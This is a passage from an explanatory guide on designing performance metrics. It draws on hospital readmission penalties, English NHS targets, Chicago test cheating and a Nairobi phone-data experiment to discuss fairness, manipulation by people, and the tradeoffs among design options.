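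The method the National Academies prefer is imperfect too, because if both hospitals neglect their poor patients, the 3-point difference is partly the hospitals' fault. *Measuring hospital-specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities* found that the difference for pneumonia, after accounting for other illnesses, varied from 3.6 points at some hospitals to −0.9 at others, where poorer patients returned less often. Poverty evidently doesn't have a fixed effect that every hospital must accept. An adjustment based on the average difference would still leave a hospital looking worse if its own difference were unusually large.

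### What peer groups changed

In fiscal year 2019, Medicare began to compare hospitals within five peer groups. It grouped hospitals by the share of their stays that were by patients eligible for both Medicare and full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The upper limit on a hospital's ratio for each condition changed from 1 to the median for its group.

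McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, applied both rules to the same data on four conditions at 3,173 hospitals. Under the new rule, the share of hospitals facing a penalty fell from 91.6% to 77.6% in the group with the most low-income patients, and from 75.9% to 74.4% among the others. Penalties remained common because a hospital is penalised if even one of its ratios is above its group's median. If results for the four conditions were independent, 15 out of 16 hospitals would have at least one such ratio.

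*Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Shashikumar, Waken and colleagues, 2022) found that, over three years, the average penalty fell by only 0.09 percentage points at hospitals with the most low-income patients. For a hospital that receives $100 million a year in the affected payments, that is $90,000 a year. The paper calls the change a "modest step toward equity". Both studies measured penalties rather than patients' health, so they can't show whether hospitals used the money to improve care or made less effort because the standard was easier to meet.

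HHS later advised Medicare to abandon peer groups eventually. HHS's *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2020) argues that all hospitals should meet the same standard, but recommends keeping the groups until hospitals with many disadvantaged patients get extra resources to help them do so. It also recommends that the expected number of readmissions reflect patients' physical and cognitive impairments, which predict poor outcomes and are more common among poorer patients.

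Adjusting for differences within hospitals seems better than using peer groups, because it accounts for patients' circumstances while still exposing low-quality care. Medicare could also publish each hospital's results for poor patients and other patients separately. The National Academies point out that, of the kinds of method they considered, only this one would reveal differences between the two groups, and that an adjusted score alone conceals them.

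None of these adjustments makes the penalty proportionate to a hospital's contribution. A hospital that does much better than average earns no bonus and loses the income from the readmissions it prevents. A critic quoted in the trade article *Hospitals Can Now Factor Socioeconomic Status into Readmissions* complains that hospitals therefore do best financially when they are exactly average.

### Checks to run in advance

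Designers can look for many of these problems in existing data before they attach a reward. They can start by calculating the metric separately for each group that might be at a disadvantage. A difference between groups doesn't prove that the metric is unfair, since their performance may really differ. The more useful comparison is the one Obermeyer and colleagues made:

1. Choose a second measure of the goal that doesn't share the metric's likely bias, such as laboratory results in place of spending.
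2. Sort people into bands with similar scores on the metric.
3. Within each band, compare the groups on the second measure.
4. If one group consistently does better or worse, look for a different quantity to measure before trying to correct the scores.

This check requires data on who belongs to each group. Leaving race out of the software's inputs didn't prevent the bias, and a hospital without records of race couldn't have found it. HHS reports that American health care doesn't routinely collect information on patients' social circumstances, so a designer may have to gather it for a sample of patients.

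The next step is to calculate scores for hypothetical performers who are equally good but work in different circumstances. Suppose two hospitals give the same care as Hospital X, but 10% of patients are poor at the first and 50% at the second. With the figures from the example above, their readmission rates would be 15.3% and 16.5%. If a penalty applied above 16%, only the second hospital would pay it, and only because more of its patients are poor. AI developers can face the same problem when a score for predicting text depends on how their models split up the text.

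When people assign the scores, designers can test for bias with paired cases. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) suggests giving health-care professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with a particular ethnic group. If the recommendations differ, the name must have influenced them. Other biases may remain even if the recommendations match, because few parts of a person's background are as easy to change in a profile as a name.

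Finally, the designer can reuse the list of actions that would raise the metric, drawn up to test its link to the goal, and write down who would bear the cost of each. For hospital readmissions, the list might begin like this:

| Way to reduce readmissions | Who might bear the cost |
|---|---|
| Telephone patients after they go home | The hospital |
| Keep patients in hospital longer | People waiting for a bed |
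| Ask relatives to provide more care | The relatives |
| Avoid patients who are likely to return | Those patients, and the hospitals that accept them |

Some of these burdens may be acceptable. A longer stay could be right for a frail patient, and relatives may be glad to help if somebody trains them. The designer should ask the people in the second column before introducing the metric, since its results won't show what they lose. If the easiest way to score well is to turn people away, the designer can also track who gets admitted, or pay more for patients who need more care.

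## Resistance to manipulation

A hospital that avoids patients who are likely to return can lower its readmission rate without falsifying anything. Vetting a metric for manipulation therefore has to cover more than fraud, and it helps to start by asking what people could alter.

### What people can alter

| What people alter | Example | Are the records accurate? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
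| The data | Ambulance staff change a recorded time of 8½ minutes to just under 8 | No | Comparison with an independent record |
| The cases counted | A school suspends disruptive pupils during test week | Yes | A count of who is missing |
| Effort on unmeasured work | A hospital cancels follow-up appointments to see new patients sooner | Yes | A measure of the neglected work |
| The rule | Officials choose a target they expect to meet anyway | Yes | Review by an outsider |

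These differences matter because most checks catch only one kind of manipulation. An auditor who compares the school's test papers with its published results will find no errors, since the suspended pupils never sat the test.

People can alter data about themselves too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. On a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to look poorer. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Some families reportedly hid their assets, and others borrowed or lent children.

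### Targets in the English health service

In 2001, England's Department of Health began to publish annual star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other parts of the National Health Service. Each rating summarised about 50 kinds of target and singled out a few as key. A poor rating brought public shame, and managers could lose their jobs over it. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects the evidence on how the organisations responded, which includes all four kinds of manipulation.

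One key target required ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening ("Category A") calls within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only about 40%. It began to count towards the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement was false. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should fall gradually as the times get longer, since nothing about traffic or geography makes 7 minutes 55 seconds much more likely than 8 minutes 5 seconds. The health regulator instead found a spike at eight minutes in some services, which strongly implied that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as faster than they were. It found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

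Reviewers can estimate how many response times staff altered by comparing the counts on either side of the target with the counts they would expect. Suppose the general pattern of an ambulance service's records suggests 60 responses between seven and eight minutes and 50 between eight and nine, but the recorded counts are 95 and 15. Staff have probably changed about 35 response times to meet the eight-minute target, which raises the service's score without getting an ambulance to anyone sooner.

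A spike can come from people hurrying to meet a deadline as well as from falsified data. Waiting times in hospital emergency departments also peaked at their four-hour target, though much less sharply, possibly because staff attended to patients who were about to exceed the limit. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor needs a second record of the same events, such as an ambulance's location data.

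Services could also manipulate the choice of cases. The share of emergency calls that they logged as Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Differences in how ill people were can hardly explain such a wide range, although some services may have been applying a vague definition in good faith. Other services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which would have raised the overall percentage at the expense of rural patients. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out that the clock stopped when any vehicle arrived, even a motorbike. One in four patients who needed to go to hospital then had to wait again for a vehicle that could take them, and the target did not count this second wait.

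To meet the four-hour emergency target, many hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured, according to surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have kept those ambulances from reaching other emergencies. Under another target, hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and inspectors found hospitals counting trolleys in hallways as beds.

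The most serious documented harm came from neglecting unmeasured work. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, according to the hospital's own incident reports, and the true number was probably higher.

Administrators had their own reasons to accept the figures. The organisations being assessed supplied much of the data, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole", and suggest that a suspicious observer could see it as central government choosing not to look for bad news. They also cite a claim that several of the government's spending targets after 1998 were relatively undemanding. In the studies they review, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed a target, but the studies looked at different practices, so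 they can't be combined into an overall rate.

### Detecting cheating in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, found a way to estimate how often people falsify data when nobody has admitted it. They had pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test given each year in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. After excluding incomplete records, they had over 40,000 sets of results, each for one class in one year. They looked for teachers or administrators who had changed answers, given them out during the test or shown pupils the questions beforehand.

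Such cheating should leave two traces. The first is an unusually large rise in a class's scores, followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, because the pupils hadn't really learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

score fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

If a class is at 0.95 this year and its pupils are at 0.10 the next, the result is 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the pupils are at 0.95 in both years, which might mean excellent teaching, the result is only about 0.91.

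The other trace is a suspicious pattern of answers. To measure it, the researchers combined four signs:

- a block of identical answers that is very unlikely to have arisen by chance;
- unusually similar answers across the class as a whole;
- much greater similarity on some questions than on others;
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils elsewhere who had the same score.

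Suspicious answers and large score fluctuations can each occur without cheating. In most classes the two were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large score fluctuations rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that it occurred in 3.4–5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cutoff they used.

In spring 2002, the school district let them test their method on new data by choosing over 100 classes to retest a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gains in reading since the previous year, in points on the test's scale. The average gain on the official test across the whole district was 14.3.

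| Classes chosen for retesting | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Suspected cheats lost more than half of their gains, while classes that seemed to have good teachers kept all of theirs. This is strong evidence that the method can tell cheating from good teaching. The second row should also worry anyone who relies on results alone, because those classes looked ordinary on the official test although their pupils had learned about half as much as usual.

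The method misses a lot of cheating, however. The researchers altered real answer sheets to see how often they would catch themselves.

| Answers changed to correct | Caught if the answers are consecutive | Caught if the answers are scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Three for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| Six for half of the class | Just over half | 34% |

A good teacher who produced the same improvement as in the second row would be wrongly flagged about 2% of the time. The estimate of 3.4–5.6% is therefore probably too low. The researchers also chose to exclude a common practice in which teachers apparently filled in the questions that pupils had left blank at the end.

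The most useful finding for a designer is that cheating rose in the classes with the most to fear from low scores. In 1996 the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it required pupils in some grades to pass the test before moving up. In classes one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of about 1.1%. Stronger classes, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. The threats were fairly weak, since the district didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period.

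Small obstacles also seem to have reduced cheating. It was 65% less common in classes that contained two grades, where a teacher would have had to work with two different tests, and about 50% more common where teachers tested their own pupils. The classes may have differed in other ways, but these correlations suggest that simple precautions can prevent a good deal of cheating.

### Pre-gaming a metric

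Chicago discovered the extent of its problem years after raising the stakes. *Pre-gaming* means searching for ways to game a metric before anyone adopts it. Manheim compares this to a *pre-mortem*, where people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The pre-mortem draws on 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington into how people's perspective in time affects their explanations of events, and the psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007. Manheim thinks pre-gaming can be very helpful but warns that people often run such exercises badly, and cites no trial of pre-gaming. The four steps below are one way to do it.

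Vetting should list everyone who can change each input, including people who handle the data before and after the event being measured. In Chicago, test papers usually reached schools a week or two early, and after the test, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers with a pencil. Writing down these two facts would have shown how a teacher could cheat. The list should also include administrators who can redefine a category, exclude a case or decide not to check.

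**The designer can ask insiders how they would raise the score without serving the goal.** The question could be: "It is a year from now. The score has risen sharply and nothing has improved. What did people do?" People who enter the data or recently left the job may know more than their managers. It is easier for them to be candid if they answer alone and anonymously. Insiders are often willing to talk. Bevan and Hood note that when inspectors visit nursing homes in the United States and Australia, a staff member nearly always gives them a useful tip.

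**Vetting should estimate the cost and gain of each way to manipulate the metric.** Suppose a teacher could earn a $2,000 bonus by altering answer sheets, which takes almost no time, and would lose about $20,000 in future earnings if caught. Cheating pays financially if the chance of being caught is below 2,000/20,000, or 10%. If a retest always exposes cheating, the school district could remove the financial incentive by retesting one class in ten, chosen at random. If the bonus doubled, the district would have to retest one class in five.

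This arithmetic overstates how many people will cheat, because most have other reasons not to. Bevan and Hood distinguish people who report their own failures, people who neither report nor hide them, people who share the goal but game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity, and people who reject the goal and falsify data to conceal what they do. They suspect that the mix shifts over time as honest managers see gaming rewarded. A designer therefore shouldn't dismiss a way to cheat just because nobody uses it in the first year.

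Reviewers should search again for ways to manipulate the metric after altering it or adding a check, because a change that blocks one route can open another. For the eight-minute ambulance target, part of the result might look like this.

| Route | Who could take it | Cost to them | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a late arrival as on time | Crews, control-room staff | Very low | Take times from the vehicle's location data |
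| Leave difficult calls out of Category A | Call handlers | Low | Have outsiders reclassify a random sample |
| Send a motorbike to stop the clock | Dispatchers | Moderate | Also time the first vehicle that can carry the patient |
| Move depots into towns | Managers | High | Report rural and urban times separately |

The first two routes deserve the most attention because they take so little effort. The threshold is another weakness, as it was in the couriers' bonus. A crew that just misses it has a lot to gain by changing the record, and a crew that will take 14 minutes has no reason to hurry. Rewarding a lower average time would reduce both problems. Designers can also use secrecy, randomisation or a cap on the reward, though each has drawbacks under other criteria.

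Manheim warns designers against trying to block every route to manipulation by prescribing exactly how people should work. If a school measures the hours that teachers spend in class, they may spend less time planning lessons and consulting colleagues. The school could require a set number of hours for these activities too, but teachers would then lose the freedom to choose whichever would help their pupils most. It is usually better to check the result than to dictate the method. Adding more metrics may not help either. Testing five subjects instead of two does not stop cheating if teachers can alter all five answer sheets.

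Checks can also become less effective once people know about them. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known the monitoring threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. Similarly, a teacher who has read about the Chicago method can avoid changing consecutive answers. A supervised retest is harder to evade because it repeats the measurement instead of looking for signs of tampering.

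### Measuring what manipulation costs

The third step of pre-gaming relies on guesses about what people would do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this behaviour directly in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders use software to set loan limits based on how a person uses their phone, and borrowers have begun to learn which habits raise their limit. The researchers built an app that recorded participants' calls, texts and other phone use, and they paid participants weekly.

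In some weeks, the app offered randomly chosen participants a reward for changing one habit, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers used the responses to estimate a cost, *c*, for each behaviour. In their model, faking gets harder the further people move from their normal habits, and a person who receives *b* cents for each action does it *b*/*c* more times a week than usual.

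| Behaviour | Estimated cost, *c* | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The pattern makes sense, because a text is easy to send, while receiving a call requires someone else's cooperation. The figures are rough, however. A simpler analysis put the response for texts at about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. The tenth of people who were best at gaming also found it at least twice as easy as the worst tenth.

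The next step was to build a robust rule that allows for how hard each behaviour is to fake. A standard rule gives the most weight to whatever best predicted the outcome before there was any reward. The robust rule uses the weights expected to predict best after people have responded to them. When predicting income, for example, the standard rule subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The robust rule cut this to 0.107 cents and dropped incoming texts, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

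Finally, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income or high intelligence. They randomly varied which rule the app used to guess and whether participants could see it. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics. The first column uses data from weeks when participants had no reward for changing their behaviour.

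| Rule | No reason to game | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed standard rule, so anticipating manipulation avoided more than half of the increase. The robust rule was only 8 cents less accurate than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to game it.

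The experiment is the most direct evidence here that a designer can reduce gaming by measuring it in advance. But phone use accounted for only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so even the robust rule distinguished poorly between people. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could be due to chance. The cost model also overestimated the effect of gaming on the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 after disclosure when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close.

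Few organisations can run an experiment like this, so it would help to know whether asking people works nearly as well. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a survey of 13 experts and 158 online workers, who predicted how much Kenyan phone users would change their habits if paid to. For seven habits that the rules relied on, the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.47, a hundredfold difference, while the costs implied by the predictions ranged only from 3.8 to 5.9. Respondents knew that sending texts was easier to fake than making calls, but not how much easier.

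The researchers' model predicts that a rule for income based on the guesses would still achieve about four-fifths of the improvement possible with measured costs. For intelligence, it predicts no improvement. Nobody tested the guess-based rules on real participants. The respondents were also not insiders, as only 17% had ever spent time in Kenya. The survey suggests that designers can ask people how a metric could be manipulated, but should be wary of their estimates of how many others would do it. Where the estimate matters, the designer could pay a few people to raise one input for a week and see how far it moves.

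### When a gameable target is still worth having

Pre-gaming will find a way to manipulate almost any metric, so a designer can't reject every metric that fails this test. The right comparison is with what would happen without the target, and by that standard the English health targets look better than the list of abuses suggests.

In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004, the official figure had fallen to 5.3%, even though more people were using the service. The National Audit Office found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. Hospital waiting lists also improved. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

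According to the London School of Economics, where Bevan works, waiting times rose in Wales as they fell in England, although the two countries had broadly similar funding and goals. This similarity makes it more likely that the ratings caused the difference, but hospitals had a reason to falsify the waiting times they reported. Spot checks at 41 English hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting at three of them, which is enough to be a concern but probably too few to explain the whole gap with Wales.

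Patient surveys are a useful check on the emergency figures, since nobody rewarded patients for their answers. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official share rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. The periods don't match exactly and patients may misremember how long they waited, but the comparison suggests that the improvement was real and less than half as large as officially reported.

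Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or to what extent worse care elsewhere had offset it. Bevan argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that the targets had brought real improvements in care. James Gubb, who took the other side of the debate, thought they had distracted attention from underlying problems that mattered to patients. Both could be right, since waiting times can improve while the quality of treatment suffers. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

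Designers can reasonably judge a gameable target by how much harm the easiest ways of gaming it would do. When ambulance staff change a recorded response time from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 59 seconds, the public gets a misleading figure but no patient waits longer. Audits can limit such falsification, and the target may still push honest services to speed up. Cancelling eye patients' follow-up appointments was much worse, because people went blind while the figures improved. If the easiest way to raise a metric would hurt somebody, the designer should block it before attaching any reward to the metric, or choose a different metric.

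## Choosing when the criteria conflict

Few metrics do well on every criterion, and improving a metric on one often makes it worse on another. Suppose a software company wants to pay its support staff a bonus for solving customers' problems. It could measure each person by the cases they close, the ratings customers give straight after each contact, or the closed cases that customers don't reopen within 30 days. None is best on every criterion, so the company has to decide which criteria to compromise on.

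### Where the conflicts come from

Immediacy conflicts with validity whenever the goal takes time to appear. A company knows at the end of each day how many cases an employee closed, but it takes weeks to learn whether the answers worked. The problem is stricter for development impact bonds, in which investors pay for a social programme and a government or donor repays them with a return if the programme achieves agreed results. Manheim points out that the parties to such a bond need a metric that they can fix in advance and measure quickly when the bond matures. A five-year bond for a preschool programme therefore can't depend on what the children earn as adults, even if higher earnings are the programme's goal.

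Simplicity conflicts with resistance to manipulation, since staff who know that closed cases earn a bonus also know that they can earn it by closing cases without solving them. A complicated formula is an unreliable defence because, as Manheim notes, the complexity can also make it harder for the designers to see how people might game the score.

Keeping a metric's formula secret prevents some gaming, but it also means people can't check the formula, which was the Houston teachers' complaint. The law sometimes settles this conflict by requiring transparency. Publishing the underlying data involves the same conflict, because it helps outsiders find errors but also helps people manipulate the result.

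Randomness can deter gaming but make rewards less fair. If a company randomly chooses which measures count towards a bonus, gaming any one of them becomes less profitable, but two people who did equally good work may get different pay. Random checks are easier to defend than random rewards. If a school district retests randomly chosen classes, honest teachers lose only some lesson time.

Low cost conflicts with all the other criteria, because most remedies need extra data or work. In Manheim's chart of design strategies, monitoring people's behaviour makes a metric fairer and harder to corrupt, but worse on cost, availability and immediacy. Spending more can ease many of these conflicts, but nobody can measure today whether a customer will come back next month, whatever the budget.

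### What each design option gains and loses

The table below condenses Manheim's discussion of eight options. It also covers validity and trust, which Manheim's own chart leaves out.

| Option | Main gains | Main losses |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate measures | Validity, resistance to manipulation | Simplicity, cost |
| One combined score | Resistance to manipulation, easier comparison | Simplicity, sometimes validity |
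| Secret metric | Resistance to manipulation by participants | Trust, fairness, immediacy |
| Metric chosen afterwards | Resistance to manipulation by participants, simplicity | Immediacy, fairness, trust |
| Random weights or rewards | Resistance to manipulation | Simplicity, fairness, validity |
| Human judgement | Validity, resistance to some manipulation | Cost, sometimes fairness |
| Capped reward | Resistance to manipulation | Motivation to improve beyond the cap |
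| No metric | Cost, simplicity | Early warning of failure, sometimes fairness |

Extra measures help most when the existing ones leave out part of the goal. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Hours spent on art are a crude measure of artistic education, but including them would reduce the pressure to cancel art classes. However, each added measure is another for teachers to attend to and for the designer to vet.

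A designer with several measures can keep them separate or add them up. Adding them up gives a single ranking and can help people with different goals agree on a metric, because each gets something they want. One measure can also offset the incentive created by another. If the support bonus depends on both cases closed and cases not reopened, an agent who closes a case carelessly gains on the first measure but loses on the second when the case is reopened. But the total may not represent a goal that anyone has, and it hides differences between groups, as it did with the two schools' pass rates.

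Secrecy works well for exams, where pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. It would fail if they didn't know the subject, because they wouldn't know what to study. Secrecy also tends to wear off, as people work out the metric by watching who gets rewarded. Managers may leak the metric if their own careers depend on the results. Manheim therefore thinks a secret metric is more useful if the designer uses it once and then replaces it, as examiners do when they write new questions each year.

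The company could instead announce five possible measures and choose among them at the end of the year. Staff wouldn't know in advance which ones to game, and the company could drop any measure that someone had obviously gamed. However, a manager might pick the measures on which a favourite employee did well. To limit this, Manheim suggests announcing the process beforehand, restricting the choice to dropping or reweighting measures already on the list, and letting an uninvolved third party decide. The company could also commit in advance to drawing the weights at random. Neither precaution gives staff faster feedback.

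The company can also test metrics against each other by randomly assigning different metrics to different teams and later comparing how well each team solved customers' problems. The drawback of random weights is that they won't match the relative importance of the tasks, except by luck.

Human reviewers can notice that a case was closed without a proper answer, but reviewing cases takes a lot of time. If a manager reviews 20 cases a month for each of 50 employees and spends six minutes on each case, the reviews take 100 hours a month. Reviewers may also favour people they like.

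### Capped rewards and the flight-duty limit

Many failures occur because people push a metric too far, so one remedy is to stop rewarding it beyond a certain point. Manheim borrows the economist Herbert Simon's term *satisficing*, which means seeking a good enough solution instead of the best possible one. For example, salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a fixed target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those who earn more for every extra sale.

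The shape of the cap matters, because people who just miss an all-or-nothing target have a strong reason to cheat. The delivery firm in the earlier example could avoid this by paying 40 cents a parcel for up to 500, and nobody would then have a financial reason to rush beyond that number.

A limit can also become a target. Regulators cap airline crews' duty hours to prevent fatigue. According to Manheim, once airlines had to log duty times, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours, though Manheim gives no figures. Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist, concluded from the case that if a measure relates to efficiency, "the limit will be used as a target".

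This could happen without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose nine crews work 9 hours a day and one works 15, for an average of 9.6. A regulator sets a limit of 13 hours, and the airline then schedules all ten crews for 12.5. The crew that worked 15 hours gets more rest, but the average rises by almost three hours. A regulator who counts only breaches of the limit would find none and consider the rule a complete success, but whether passengers are safer depends on how quickly the risk of a mistake rises with each extra hour.

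Before setting a limit, the designer should ask who saves money by getting close to it. With a limit on crew working hours, the airline does, because longer days mean more flights from the same number of crews. The regulator could therefore track average hours and fatigue reports as well as breaches.

Caps can also make people complacent. Manheim describes climate schemes in which countries that beat their emissions targets could transfer credits to places that missed theirs. The targets were too easy, so there were too many credits, and nobody had a reason to cut emissions further once they had met their target. Manheim suggests an emissions tax might have worked better because it rewards every further cut.

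### When undisclosed weights beat a published formula

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood similarly proposed more randomness in how the government assessed hospitals in the English health service.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, use American law schools to show what can happen when the weights are public. The magazine U.S. News ranked the schools by a published formula, which in 2013 weighted reputation at 40%, selectivity at 25%, graduates' employment at 20% and faculty resources at 15%. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. The magazine had said in 2010 that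 it would no longer be completely open about its method.

Ederer and colleagues built a model to find out when hiding the weights is worthwhile. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. Before the work begins, the employer announces two possible pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and says it will choose between them at random. The worker therefore knows what the employer values but not the exact weights.

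To see how this changes a support worker's choice, suppose the worker has 19 hours a week for customers and can answer 10 emails or 9 calls an hour.

| Pay formula | Pay for 190 emails | Pay for 90 emails and 90 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents for each | $114 | $108 |
| $1 per email, 20 cents per call | $190 | $108 |
| 20 cents per email, $1 per call | $38 | $108 |

With the published rate of 60 cents, the worker earns most by answering only emails. If the company instead tosses a coin at the end of the week to choose between the other two formulas, answering only emails still pays $114 on average, but the worker gets either $190 or $38. Splitting the work evenly guarantees $108. A worker who dislikes risk enough will give up an average of $6 for that certainty.

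If the company knew that this worker found calls slower, it could get the same result by paying 67 cents for a call. But other workers may find emails slower. Letting workers choose between two published formulas doesn't help, because each will pick the formula that pays more for the task they already find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that in their model no menu of published linear formulas (fixed pay plus a fixed rate for each task) can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

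The disadvantage of the coin toss is that workers bear more risk and want higher pay in return. A published formula is therefore better if any of these conditions holds:

- The employer knows which task each worker finds easier.
- Workers don't mind risk enough to spread their effort.
- The employer has little need for a balance between the tasks.

Ederer and colleagues also prove that the best random scheme beats every published linear one when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other. By contrast, if the support worker could answer only 3 calls an hour, handling equal numbers of emails and calls would cost more than half of the average pay, and few people would pay that much for certainty. The best random scheme also wins when the performance measures contain little noise, including when workers are very averse to risk, or when the noise affects both measures in much the same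 way.

These results are theoretical and assume that the employer can use only linear formulas. An employer who could use a formula of any complexity could publish one that does at least as well at lower cost, but workers would probably struggle to understand it.

The scheme is also fairer than it sounds, because in the table chance affects only the worker who neglects calls. It is less fair when people can't choose their mix of work, so a company that assigns someone only to emails shouldn't let a coin toss decide whether emails count.

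### Giving manipulable data less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a designer who publishes the formula can still reduce gaming by giving manipulable data less weight than the statistics seem to justify.

Suppose a search engine ranks websites by a score based on their text. It wants the ranking to reflect each site's true quality, but owners can also raise the score by adding popular search terms. Owners differ in their gaming ability, meaning how skilled they are at this and how willing they are to do it. They also game more when the score has more influence on the ranking. If *w* is the weight the search engine gives to the score, then in the simplest version of the model

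score = true quality + *w* × gaming ability,

and the site's place in the ranking depends on *w* × score. Gaming ability therefore affects the ranking in proportion to *w*². Halving the weight halves the credit that a site gets for its quality but cuts the undeserved credit for gaming by three-quarters.

When quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error in the ranking, after correcting for the average amount of gaming, is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴. The (1 − *w*)² term comes from giving quality too little credit, and the *w*⁴ term comes from rewarding gaming.

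| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep updating the weight to fit new data until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimise the error, allowing for how owners respond | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who expects no gaming does no better here than one who ignores the score. Most of the improvement comes from updating the weight after people respond. Lowering it further, from 0.68 to 0.59, cuts the remaining error by about 9%. This helps because using the data slightly less than is ideal adds almost no error at first, while the drop in gaming reduces error immediately.

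The designer has to stick to the lower weight, which can be hard. With a weight of 0.59, owners game less and the scores become more informative. An analyst who studied the new data would conclude that the right weight was 0.74. If the search engine kept following such advice, owners would game more again, and the weight would settle back at 0.68. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores may lose money to rivals that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore think a government might need to intervene in such markets.

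The result also depends on what the designer wants. A college might value the ability to prepare for a test, because it helps students later. In the example above, if this ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the one that repeated updating would reach. A higher weight may also be right if the designer wants the behaviour itself, such as extra sales. If everyone games to the same extent, the designer can subtract the same amount from every score and does not need to lower the weight.

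The best weight for a metric also depends on how gaming relates to quality. If the worst sellers on a shopping site buy the most fake reviews, the gap in ratings between good and bad sellers shrinks. The best weight on ratings can then be higher than the weight estimated from data collected before the gaming began, though still lower than the weight that repeated updating would reach.

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, and their lesson is qualitative. The robust rule in the Nairobi phone experiment applied the same idea to several behaviours at once, with some success. Designers should probably try this before hiding the formula, because it lets people see the formula and check their own scores.

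### Scoring the three support metrics

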